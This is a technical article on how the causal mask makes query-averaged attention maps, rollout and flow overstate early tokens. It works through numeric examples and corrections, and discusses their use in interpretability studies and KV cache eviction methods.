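# Early-token bias when attention maps are combined under a causal mask

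## Attention maps, the causal mask and what it means to overstate a token

A decoder-only language model, the type behind most chat assistants, reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it combines information from the tokens so far using an operation called attention. For each position in the text, the model computes weights over the tokens available to that position and takes a weighted average of their contents. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and are easy to extract from a running model, so researchers often display them, or scores derived from them, as a map of which tokens mattered.

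A large model produces a separate table of attention weights for every head in every layer, hundreds or thousands of them for one text, and a single score per token requires combining them. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last token. Adding or multiplying the tables can therefore rank early tokens high even when no position gives them unusually high weight, which is a known problem.

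### The attention matrix and its mask

In a text of n tokens, the model holds a vector at each position and computes a query, a key and a value from it. The model scores position j for position i by taking the dot product of query i with key j and dividing by the square root of their dimension. A softmax then turns the scores for query i into weights that sum to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output at position i is the weighted average of the value vectors. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) derives this standard formulation in full.

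The attention weights form a square matrix A. Each row belongs to a query position i, the token that is attending, and each column belongs to a key position j, the token that receives the attention. The entry A(i, j) is the weight that query i puts on key j. Each row sums to 1, so the n rows hold a total weight of n. The column sums can vary, but their average is always 1.

The causal mask allows query i to attend only to keys 1 to i. Without it, a model in training could use the token it was supposed to predict. The model replaces the score of every later key with minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that key's weight zero and leaves a lower-triangular matrix. In a text of n tokens, n − j + 1 queries can therefore attend to key j. If the text has 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 queries can attend to the first token, but only one can attend to the last.

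The mask acts before the softmax, so each query's attention weights sum to 1 however few keys are visible to it. Query 1 always gives token 1 a weight of 1, whatever that token is. If query i spreads its attention equally, each of its i visible keys gets a weight of 1/i, which is large for early queries and small for late ones. A method's uniform baseline is the map it returns when every query spreads its attention equally. This baseline isolates the early-token weight that comes from the mask alone.

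The model stacks many layers, and each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own attention matrix. A layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at each position, so part of what a position holds passes to the next layer along the residual path, without going through attention. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, write the combined step as (1 − λ)I + λA, where I is the identity matrix (each position keeps its own content) and the mixing weight λ is the share of the layer's update credited to attention. Their formula, like all the methods below, leaves out the feed-forward blocks and normalisation steps in each layer.

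There are four common ways of combining the matrices:

- A query-averaged map sums or averages each column over query positions, which gives the attention that each key receives.
- A head-averaged map is the mean of one layer's attention matrices over its heads.
- Attention rollout multiplies the layers' matrices together, usually after adding a residual term to each, to estimate how much of an output position's content came from each input token.
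- Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between an input token and an output position.

People often chain them. Rollout, for instance, usually starts from head-averaged matrices.

Attention sinks produce a pattern much like the effect of the causal mask. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that the model has learned to give much attention regardless of the token's meaning. A sink appears within individual rows, where a query puts most of its weight on one uninformative token even though other tokens are visible. The mask's effect does not depend on this learned behavior and appears as soon as someone combines rows with different numbers of visible keys.

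### Four tokens

Suppose a text has four tokens, and one head scores key 3 higher than every other key by ln 2 (about 0.69), whichever query is asking. All the other scores are equal. After the softmax, each query that can see token 3 gives it twice the weight of any other visible token:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Visible keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
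| Query 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Query 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |
| Query 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 4 |
| Visible queries | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

Token 3 is the only token that any query weights more heavily than the other tokens available to it. The 1 in the top row and the halves in the row below it are large because the causal mask leaves those queries only one and two tokens to attend to. A good map of what this head selects should rank token 3 first.

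Summing the columns instead gives token 1 a total of 1.95 and token 3 only 0.90. Without the mask, the same scores give every query the row (1/5, 1/5, 2/5, 1/5). The columns then sum to 0.8, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8, so token 3 receives twice as much attention as any other token. Only the mask differs between the two cases, so it accounts for the whole reversal. Token 1 is not an attention sink in this example, because no query gives it more weight than any other token that query can see.

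### Total use, preference and effect

Whether 1.95 against 0.90 is a mistake depends on what the map is for.

The figures are correct as a measure of a token's total use over the text. Four queries attend to token 1, and their weights on it add up to 1.95. Early tokens serve more queries than later ones. This matters for memory management because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Kim and Park (2026) point out in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* that a stored key-value pair may contribute to every later step. When memory runs short, the software has to discard some entries, and one well-known method, H2O, discards those with the lowest column sums.

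Even there, the column sum can accurately total a token's past use and still poorly predict its future use, which is what matters when deciding whether to keep it. Few queries have been able to attend to a recent token, but that doesn't mean later queries will give it little attention. *AhaKV* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores that H2O produced for one head of LLaMA2 on a 3,600-token sequence. The scores fell steadily with position, and H2O disproportionately discarded tokens beyond position 1,500.

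A map of preference instead measures how strongly the queries that can see a token favour it over their other visible keys. The number of those queries should not affect the result. Token 3 ranks first because it gets twice the weight of each alternative in both rows where it is visible. Token 1 never gets more weight than token 2 in rows where both are visible.

Research on attention sinks uses measures of both total use and preference, which are easy to confuse. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) scores a token by averaging its column over the queries that can attend to it, and counts a head as having a sink on the first token when that average exceeds 0.3. This average is close to a measure of preference, but it still includes the forced weight of 1 in the top row. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey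 of more than 200 studies, stresses that a sink must combine very high attention with little information. Its formal criterion for high attention is based on total use, since a token's raw column sum must exceed the mean column sum by a factor τ.

That criterion can exclude later tokens however much attention they receive. The mean column sum is always 1, and no column can sum to more than the number of queries that can see its token. With τ = 1,000, the survey's example value, no token from position 1,001 onward in a 2,000-token text could qualify, even if every query that saw it gave it all its weight. This hardly matters when studying the first token, but it partly predetermines the result when studying where in a text sinks occur.

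The third use a map may have is to show how much a token changes one particular prediction. The direct check is to measure the token's influence by perturbing or removing it and recording how far the output moves, or by computing the gradient that approximates this. The total over all rows is mostly irrelevant here. For the prediction that follows token 4 in a one-layer model, only the last row matters, and it does rank token 3 first.

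A token's effect also depends on its value vector. The attention output is a weighted average of value vectors, so a heavily weighted token with a short value vector contributes little. Kim and Park therefore multiply their importance score by the length of the value vector. If token 3's value vector were a quarter as long as the others, it would contribute 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.1 to the last row's average, measured in units of the others' length, while each of the other three tokens would contribute 0.2. Token 3 would then contribute the least despite having the largest weight. Something similar happens with sinks in real models. In LLaMA3-8B Base, Gu, Pang and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than the average for other tokens. Removing a token also redistributes its weight among the rest. Without token 3, query 4 would give each remaining token a weight of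 1/3, so the change in the output also depends on their value vectors.

With several layers, early tokens have some real effect on the final position that the last row of a single attention matrix cannot show. Information from token 1 can reach the final position directly, or through token 2 or token 3, whose vectors already contain some of it. It would therefore be wrong to treat all early-token weight as an artefact and remove it.

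The claim "this map overstates token 1" is therefore incomplete unless we specify the quantity the map is supposed to track. The 1.95 is a correct total, but it is a wrong measure of preference for token 1 and has no fixed relation to the token's effect. Early-token bias means importance that a map gives early positions beyond what a stated reference gives them. The reference might be the uniform baseline or measured influence, and the same map can be biased relative to one but not the other.

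### Where rollout and flow come from

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout and flow to help interpret attention in deep layers. By layer 6, the vector at position j is a mixture of many input tokens, so we can no longer infer much about token j from a weight on position j. Rollout and flow trace the weights back to the input. The paper averages each layer's heads, then mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to account for the residual path, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1/2 everywhere.

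They tested the methods on a small model they had trained, with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and vectors of dimension 128. It used the same building blocks as GPT-2 but had no causal mask, which makes it an encoder: every position could see the whole input. The model predicted whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural, and it was right in 96% of cases. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets".

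For each input token they then computed a blank-out score. They replaced the token with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. This is measured influence, so the experiment concerns effect on one prediction. Over 2,000 test samples, they compared the ranking of tokens by blank-out with the ranking by each kind of attention, taken from the special position that feeds the classifier. These are the average rank correlations, where 1 means identical order:

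| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. Their advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests, because raw attention in the first layer, which can be read off without a matrix product, already reaches 0.69. Results vary widely between samples, with a reported spread of 0.24 around rollout's 0.71 and 0.39 around raw attention's 0.29. Last-layer agreement with input gradients was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On a second model, a DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment, no method scored above 0.14.

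All of this evidence comes from encoders, where every token is visible to the same number of queries, so early tokens lack the advantage that a causal mask gives them. In their conclusion, Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder both methods "will be biased toward" the initial tokens, and recommended first normalising by the "receptive field of attention".

Researchers have continued to apply rollout to decoders. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) includes rollout maps for three decoders (Qwen2-1.5b, Gemma2-2b and Llama3.2-3b) and three models without a causal mask. In both groups, the weight was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart. Since this also happened without the mask, the mask cannot be the whole explanation, but we can't tell from the maps alone how much of the decoders' concentration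 it caused. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that under a causal mask the context of each token converges towards the first token as depth grows, so the warning is more serious for deeper models.

Abnar and Zuidema suggested the normalisation but gave no formula. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, later proposed a divisor for flow through decoders, but they describe the bias as favouring later tokens, whereas Abnar and Zuidema had warned of a bias towards earlier ones.

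In a masked matrix, "receptive field" can mean the number of keys a query can attend to, which determines the typical size of a weight in that query's row. It can also mean the number of queries that can attend to a key, which determines how many terms that key's column contains. Correcting for one does not correct for the other. Neither count transfers easily to rollout. The query in rollout's last row can attend to all n tokens, so rescaling by n does not change their order.

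## What averaging over query positions and heads does to early tokens

A query-averaged map depends on how many keys each query can see and how many queries can see each key. If attention is uniform, these counts alone determine the map, so we can calculate exactly how much early-token weight the causal mask produces.

### The column sums of uniform attention

With uniform attention, key j receives 1/j from query j, 1/(j + 1) from the next query, and so on to the end of the text. Its column sums to

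1/j + 1/(j + 1) + ... + 1/n

If each token in a four-token text attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the columns of the attention map sum to 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Dividing these sums by the number of queries gives averages but doesn't change the ranking, because every column is scaled by the same factor.

The gap is much larger in longer texts. With 1,000 tokens, uniform attention gives:

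| Key position | Visible queries | Average weight from those queries | Column sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0075 | 7.485 |
| 2 | 999 | 0.0065 | 6.485 |
| 10 | 991 | 0.0047 | 4.657 |
| 100 | 901 | 0.0026 | 2.308 |
| 500 | 501 | 0.0014 | 0.695 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |

The first token receives about 7,485 times as much attention as the last. The first 100 tokens receive 33% of all the attention, and the last 100 receive 0.5%. Every token up to position 368 has a column sum above the average of 1. Doubling the length of the text adds only about 0.69 to the first token's column sum but halves the last token's.

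Before training, a model's attention is roughly uniform. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that an untrained model's queries and keys are random vectors whose dot product is close to zero on average, so the softmax for the query at position i gives each visible key a weight of about 1/i. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current models use to represent word order by rotating queries and keys, doesn't change this, because a rotated random vector has the same distribution as the original. Training changes the attention weights, so the uniform baseline is a reference for comparison with a trained model's attention map, not a prediction of it.

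No single row contains this slope. The last query gives every token the same weight, 1/n, so Chowdhury finds a flat profile when reading one uniform layer from the final position. Averaging the rows of one uniform layer gives exactly the same result as stacking a second uniform layer on top and reading the last row of the product, because the second layer's final query also weights every row below it by 1/n. A query-averaged map of a single layer can therefore have the same positional slope as a two-layer rollout that omits the residual path.

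### Two causes

Each column sum in the table is the product of the values in the two columns before it. More queries can attend to an early key, and they give it more weight on average because some of them have very few other keys to attend to. Compared with the last token, the first token can be attended to by 1,000 times as many queries and receives about 7.5 times as much weight per query on average.

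A few rows account for most of the difference in average weight. The first ten queries, just 1% of all queries, contribute 2.93 of the first token's 7.49, or 39%.

The effect is easy to see in models that split an image into patches and process them row by row, like text. Under a causal mask, every query can attend to the first patch. *VidLaDA* (2026), which presents a video model with bidirectional attention, points out that this position corresponds to a fixed place in the image, such as the top-left corner. With a 16 by 16 grid of patches and uniform attention under a causal mask, the top row would receive 23% of the total attention and the bottom row 0.2%. Laid over any image, this map would make the model appear to focus on the top.

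In the four-token example, a head gives token 3 twice the weight of any other visible token. Here are its column sums, along with what happens when we even out only one of the two counts:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform baseline | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Column sum | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Column sum divided by visible queries | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
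| Column sum after multiplying each row by its number of visible keys | 3.55 | 2.55 | 3.10 | 0.80 |

Token 3 ranks third in the plain column sums, behind tokens 1 and 2, even though the head never gives either of them more attention than token 3 in a row where token 3 is visible. In the two rows where it is visible, token 3 receives 0.90 in total, while tokens 1 and 2 receive 0.45 each. The first two rows, where token 3 is masked, add 1.50 to token 1 and 0.50 to token 2.

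Either cause alone is enough to keep token 1 in first place. Dividing each token's total by the number of queries it is visible to removes the advantage of being visible more often, but token 1 still leads token 3 by 0.49 to 0.45 because its average includes the forced weight of 1 in the top row. Multiplying each row by its number of visible keys instead removes the advantage of that forced weight, because a scaled weight of 1 means an equal share in every row. Token 1 still leads by 3.55 to 3.10 because its sum has four terms and token 3's has only two.

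The size of the mask's effect also depends on how far back a head attends. Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over only the ten most recent tokens, including the current one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, every column from position 10 to position 991 sums to exactly 1. The first token's column sums to 2.93 and the last token's to 0.1, so the bias is confined to the two ends. For a head that attends locally, the uniform baseline therefore greatly overstates how much early-token weight the mask produces. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* analyses models that impose such a window in every layer, and suggests that a smaller window reduces the bias towards early tokens.

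### Averaging over heads

All the heads in a layer have the same causal mask, so the average of their attention matrices also has zeros above the diagonal. Its rows still sum to 1, and the same number of queries can attend to each key. If every head attends uniformly, the average is the same uniform matrix, with the same column sums. Head averaging therefore neither creates nor removes the mask's effect. Herasimchyk and colleagues use the linearity of averaging to extend their results from a single head to the average of many.

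We also get the same result whether we average over heads or queries first, since both operations are sums. The column sum of the head-averaged matrix is the average of the heads' column sums.

Averaging over heads favours any token that many heads attend to. Suppose a layer has eight heads, and for one query each head puts 0.5 on token 1 and 0.5 on a later token that no other head attends to. The two tokens are tied within each head, but in the average token 1 keeps its 0.5 while each of the eight later tokens gets 0.5/8 = 0.0625. Token 1 therefore appears eight times as important as any of the others. With 32 heads the ratio would be 32.

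This second effect comes from a learned attention sink, not from the mask. It occurs within a single row, where the query can attend to every token involved. It would be just as large if the shared token were in the middle of the text, or if the model had no causal mask. In a long text, it is also easy to distinguish from uniform attention, which gives token 1 a weight of only 1/n in the last row.

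Nevertheless, causal masking and attention sinks are related through training. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that sinks are a consequence of causal masking, because the first token is always visible and so is a convenient place for attention that a query doesn't need elsewhere. Gu and colleagues trace the high weights to the direction of the first token's key, which gives it high scores. So the mask may help explain why a model learned to put its sink on the first token.

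A map can contain both a sink and the slope from the mask. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, every query after the first puts half its attention on token 1 and spreads the other half equally over its remaining visible keys. Token 1's column then sums to 500.5, far above the 7.49 that uniform attention would give it. Token 2's column sums to 3.74 and the last token's to 0.0005. Excluding the first token from the map, as people sometimes do to deal with sinks, removes the sink but leaves the slope from the mask almost unchanged. Token 2 then ranks first, with about 7,477 times the weight of the last token.

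A plain average also weights every head equally, even though some heads add much more to the layer's output than others. For models with rotary position encoding, Herasimchyk and colleagues avoid this by building their matrices from each head's value vectors and output projection as well as its attention weights. This can reduce the contribution of a head that attends heavily to a sink but copies little from it.

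### Averaging before or after multiplying layers

The order of operations does matter once a method multiplies layers together, as attention rollout does. Suppose a model has two layers with two heads each. Call the attention matrices of the first layer B₁ and B₂, and those of the second C₁ and C₂. Averaging the heads first and then multiplying gives

½(C₁ + C₂) × ½(B₁ + B₂) = ¼(C₁B₁ + C₁B₂ + C₂B₁ + C₂B₂)

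Multiplying each head's matrices first and then averaging gives ½(C₁B₁ + C₂B₂). This leaves out the terms C₁B₂ and C₂B₁, which represent information that passes through one head in the first layer and the other head in the second.

These missing terms can completely change the result. Take a text of four tokens, ignore the residual path, and let each query put all its weight on one position:

| | Head 1 attends to | Head 2 attends to |
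| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 2, query 4 | Position 3 | Position 2 |
| Layer 1, query 3 | Token 3 | Token 1 |
| Layer 1, query 2 | Token 1 | Token 2 |

If we multiply head by head, head 1 leads from query 4 to position 3 and then to token 3. Head 2 leads to position 2 and then to token 2. Token 1 gets nothing. If we average first, query 4 is split between positions 2 and 3, and half of what each of those positions holds comes from token 1:

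| Weight in the last row | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average heads, then multiply | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Multiply head by head, then average | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Multiply head by head after swapping the heads of layer 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last line shows why multiplying head by head is hard to defend. The numbering of heads is arbitrary because a layer adds the outputs of its heads together. Swapping two heads along with all their parameters doesn't change what the model computes, yet in this example it moves token 1 from none of the weight to all of it. Head 1 in layer 1 has no special connection to head 1 in layer 2, since every head in layer 2 receives the combined output of layer 1.

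Averaging first gives the same answer however we number the heads, and it includes all four routes, but it assumes that they are equally strong. In a real model, a head in layer 2 might depend mostly on the output of one head in layer 1. Token 1's true share in the example could then be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we can't determine it from attention weights alone.

The uniform baseline doesn't depend on this choice. If all the heads attend uniformly, the two orders give the same product.

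Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the error from a similar shortcut. They averaged each layer's matrices over many texts and then multiplied the averages, instead of computing a rollout for each text and averaging the rollouts. They compared the last rows from the two methods using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight has to move and how far, as a fraction of the text's length. In all the models and datasets they tested, the shortcut added an error of at most 0.0065, compared with an average distance of 0.09 between their rollout and measured influence. That is reassuring for an average profile over positions, but it doesn't show how large the error is when averaging heads on a single text, where the goal is usually to rank individual tokens.

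### How recent studies average

Some studies avoid the slope by using only one row of the attention map. *Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2024) examines social bias by comparing models' attention to two people mentioned in a question, such as a grandson and a grandfather. It averages over heads but uses only the last prompt token as the query. That query can attend to both people, so the mask gives neither an advantage and no correction is needed.

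Reading one row doesn't remove every counting problem. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, also averaged over heads and read the last token's row, using the last layer. They added up the attention to every occurrence of an answer letter, and compared prompts with and without text that pushed the model towards one answer. That text mentions the letter again and makes the prompt longer. Suppose a 100-token prompt mentions option B twice, and an added sentence of 20 tokens mentions it a third time. If attention were uniform, the total for B would rise from 2/100 = 0.020 to 3/120 = 0.025. Sun and Kok found that attention to the incorrect answer rose with the added text, and some of that rise could come from the extra mention alone.

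Researchers studying reasoning models often average attention over queries to find which steps the model keeps attending to. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. For each head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few sentences.

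Averaging a column instead of summing it corrects for the number of later sentences that can attend to a given sentence, but not for the number of keys those later sentences can attend to. In a solution of average length (144 sentences), sentence 10 would still score about 2.5 times as high as sentence 130 if all sentences were equally long and attention were uniform. This calculation leaves out the question's tokens, which would reduce the ratio. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that position in the text confounds their receiver-head results.

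The shared mask can also increase the agreement between heads. Sentence scores from different receiver heads had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for heads chosen at random. Heads with nothing in common except the mask can produce correlated scores because they all give earlier sentences more weight, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.45 is better evidence than the 0.60 alone that receiver heads identify the same important sentences. The scores also had a modest correlation of 0.22 with each sentence's effect on later ones, which the researchers measured by replacing the sentence and letting the model continue.

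In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) averaged attention over both heads and query positions in the base version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They ranked heads by how far back each attends on average and treated the top 30% as global heads. They averaged the attention matrices of those heads, then scored each token by the average attention it received from response tokens 10 to 100 positions later.

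This range gives most tokens the same number of queries, and dividing by the number of queries corrects the scores of the rest. Neither step corrects for the number of keys each query can see. With uniform attention, a token at position 101 would score about 0.0066 and a token at position 901 about 0.0010, so the earlier token would score more than six times as high. Li and colleagues knew that queries at different positions have different amounts of text to attend to. In a separate score for how far back each token attends, they capped distances at ten tokens to "downweight absolute positional artifacts", but they made no equivalent adjustment to the score for attention received.

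They nevertheless found that high-scoring tokens became more common towards the end of a response, the opposite of what this bias would produce. But that pattern could also come from differences in the query distances averaged for each token. A token 20 positions from the end is scored only by queries 10 to 20 positions later, while an earlier token's average also includes queries up to 100 positions away. If attention declines with distance, the last tokens will get higher scores for this reason alone.

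To check whether the scores reflect real influence, Li and colleagues replaced tokens with other likely ones in 70 maths problems and let the model continue. They then measured the word overlap between the new and original continuations, where 1 means the same set of words. Overlap was 0.534 after changes to high-scoring tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-scoring ones, and the high-scoring changes had the larger effect in 87% of trials. This is direct evidence that the score contains useful information, but the test separates a token's content from its position only if the two groups of tokens came from similar positions.

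Position matters here because Li and colleagues used the score to train the model. In one of their methods, the 40% of tokens with the highest scores received 1.5 times the usual credit or blame for whether the answer was correct. Any advantage a token got from its position would therefore affect which parts of a response the training reinforced.

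## Correcting a query-averaged map

The simplest way to correct a query-averaged map is to avoid averaging over queries. Within a given layer, the last query's row is enough to show which tokens a head uses to predict the next token. In the four-token example, token 3 ranks first in that row.

Other questions involve many predictions, such as which sentences of a document a model repeatedly attends to while it writes a summary. To answer them, we have to combine rows and correct for the mask. The table below shows how the main corrections score the four tokens. The last column gives the first token's score divided by the last token's, assuming uniform attention over 1,000 tokens. A fair measure of preference would give 1.

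| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | First-to-last ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Column sum, uncorrected | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 7,485 |
| Last row only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Column sum divided by visible queries | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 7.5 |
| The same, with each row first multiplied by its visible keys | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Sum of the last two rows | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |
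| Sum with a forgetting factor of 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Column sum recomputed without the mask | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Column sum divided by the uniform baseline | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 1 |

All but one of the corrections rank token 3 first. But the corrections rest on different assumptions, and some can create a bias towards late tokens.

### Dividing by visible queries, multiplying by visible keys

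Dividing each column's total by its number of visible queries gives an average per query. *ZipCache* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this average to decide which tokens' keys and values to store at higher precision. The paper identifies both causes of the early-token advantage, longer columns and larger weights in short rows, but its formula only divides by the number of non-zero entries in the column, which under a causal mask is the number of visible queries. The forced weight of 1 in the top row therefore still keeps token 1 ahead of token 3.

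We can remove the rest of the advantage by also multiplying each row by its number of visible keys before averaging. An entry of 1 then means an equal share of that query's attention, so uniform attention gives every token an average of 1. Token 3 gets 1.5 in the third row and 1.6 in the fourth, for an average of 1.55.

Even this map isn't perfectly neutral. The head scores tokens 1, 2 and 4 equally, but they end up with 0.89, 0.85 and 0.80. Token 1 gains from the first row, which always contributes 1 regardless of the head's scores. If we drop that row, token 1 falls to 0.85 and ties with token 2. Both still lead token 4 because the second row contains only tokens 1 and 2, whereas token 4 always shares its row with the higher-scoring token 3. The correction accounts for the number of tokens in a row but not for their scores.

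The early-token bias that remains after full correction can matter in a long text. Suppose token 501 of 1,000 receives half the attention of every query that can see it, and all other attention is spread evenly. The fully corrected scores then fall from 0.75 for the first token to 0.5 for every token after position 501, even though the head has no preference among these tokens.

Treating uniform attention as neutral causes a much larger error when a head attends locally. Take the head that spreads its attention equally over the ten most recent tokens. Its column sums are already flat from position 10 to position 991. Dividing each sum by the number of queries that can attend to that token gives position 10 a score of 0.001 and position 991 a score of 0.1. Position 10 scores lower because the mask lets 991 queries attend to it, though only the first ten do. Also multiplying each row by its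 number of visible keys makes position 991 score about 6,800 times as high as position 10. This bias is nearly as large as the one in the uncorrected map of uniform attention, but it favors late tokens instead of early ones.

For this head, we should count only the tokens within its reach. Each query then has ten keys and each key has ten queries, except near the ends, and the map stays flat. Real heads rarely have such a sharp limit, so we should check how a head's attention declines with distance before applying either count. Averaging the heads first makes this harder, since one layer can contain both local heads and heads that attend much further back.

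The full correction also gives late rows a lot of influence. A weight of 0.02 counts as 0.2 if it comes from query 10 and as 20 if it comes from query 1,000. If every query puts half its attention on the first token, the later half of the queries supplies 75% of that token's corrected score. Scores for late keys are unreliable because they average very few queries, and the last key's score depends on just one. Leaving out keys that few queries can attend to is safer than ranking them alongside the rest.

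The row correction is also easy to apply in the wrong direction. *Evict3R* (Mahdi, Ayar and colleagues, 2025) manages the cache of a vision model that reconstructs 3D scenes from video frames. Its formula is meant to correct for both counts, because early steps have fewer keys and older tokens have had longer to collect attention. As printed, however, it divides each step's weights by the number of keys instead of multiplying, so short rows count even more. Dividing the four-token example's rows by their visible keys and its columns by their visible queries gives tokens 1 to 4 scores of 0.35, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.05. In a uniform 1,000-token map, the first token would score 1,644 times as high as the last, compared with 7.5 times without any row correction.

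In a figure showing the model's attention, Mahdi and colleagues multiply each row by its frame number, which is a correction in the right direction. The printed formula may do little harm in their system, which always keeps the first frame's tokens. The number of keys per step also stops growing once the cache reaches its limit, so dividing by it scales all later steps equally.

### Accumulated attention in cache eviction

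KV cache eviction is a practical test of these scores, because discarding the wrong tokens makes the model perform worse. It tests how useful a token is to later queries, which is different from the token's effect on one prediction.

*SpAtten* (2020) scored each token in BERT and GPT-2 by the total attention it received across heads and layers, then removed the lowest-scoring tokens from all later layers. *H2O* (2023) keeps a separate total for each head and layer, so it can discard a token in one head and keep it in another. On COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible cause or effect, the model OPT-30B scored 84 with H2O, 82 with SpAtten's method and 85 with the full cache.

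H2O also keeps the most recent tokens regardless of their attention totals. This informally corrects for the mask, since few queries could attend to those tokens. The correction stops abruptly at the edge of the protected group, where a token visible to a few dozen queries is ranked against tokens visible to thousands.

Gu and colleagues prove in *AhaKV* that the expected total weight a key receives falls with its position. They assume that queries and keys are independent random vectors whose components have mean 0 and variance 1, so all the visible keys in a row have the same expected weight. The expected totals for keys j and j + 1 therefore differ only because of row j, where key j is visible and key j + 1 is masked. Key j's total is higher by its expected weight in that row.

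That weight is 1/j because the row's weights sum to 1 and its j visible keys get equal weight on average. The expected totals under these assumptions are therefore the column sums of uniform attention. They drop by 1 between tokens 1 and 2, but by only 0.002 between tokens 500 and 501. The proof applies to a head that gives all visible keys equal weight on average, and a trained head, such as the local one above, can behave differently.

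In a test of LLaMA3-8B, He and colleagues put a maths problem from the GSM8k benchmark at the end of the prompt, after worked examples. The tokens of the question itself received low importance scores when attention was summed down each column, but high scores when each sum was divided by the number of queries that could attend to the token.

On the whole benchmark, the model answered 53.75% of problems correctly with ZipCache, 35.48% with MiKV, and 55.88% with an uncompressed cache. MiKV is an earlier method that uses column sums and stores the same proportion of tokens at the same precision as ZipCache. We can't credit the whole 18-point gain over MiKV to dividing by visible queries, because ZipCache also rounds the stored numbers differently. When He and colleagues stored every token at the same precision, replacing a plain token-by-token rounding scheme with theirs raised accuracy from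 49.81% to 54.74%.

### Using only recent queries

Using only the r most recent queries removes most of the difference in how many queries each token is visible to, because every token up to position n − r + 1 is visible to all r of them. The rows also have similar lengths when the text is much longer than the window. If attention is uniform over a 1,000-token text, tokens 1 to 969 each receive a total of 0.0325 from the last 32 queries.

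The window has to be short enough to exclude the misleading rows. In the four-token example, summing the last two rows gives token 3 a total of 0.90, twice that of token 1. Including the second row as well raises tokens 1 and 2 to 0.95 each, ahead of token 3, because the causal mask sets token 3's weight in that row to zero.

Keys inside the window are still visible to different numbers of queries. The last of the 1,000 tokens has a total of only 0.001, since 31 of the 32 queries can't attend to it. For a map, we can divide each key's total by the number of queries in the window that can attend to it, which leaves a difference of less than 2% between the first and last tokens. Eviction software can keep all the tokens in the window.

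AhaKV uses this combination. It scores the prompt's tokens with the most recent queries and keeps the tokens at those positions in any case. Gu and colleagues tested it on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, with room for 1,000 tokens in the cache (720 for LLaMA2), of which 32 were reserved for recent tokens. These are the average scores, along with those of SnapKV, an earlier method that also uses a recent window:

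| | Full cache | H2O | SnapKV | AhaKV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.94 | 38.93 | 40.99 | 41.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.47 | 36.24 | 41.30 | 41.84 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 27.28 | 24.51 | 26.39 | 26.78 |
| Gemma-7B | 33.25 | 31.09 | 32.39 | 33.08 |

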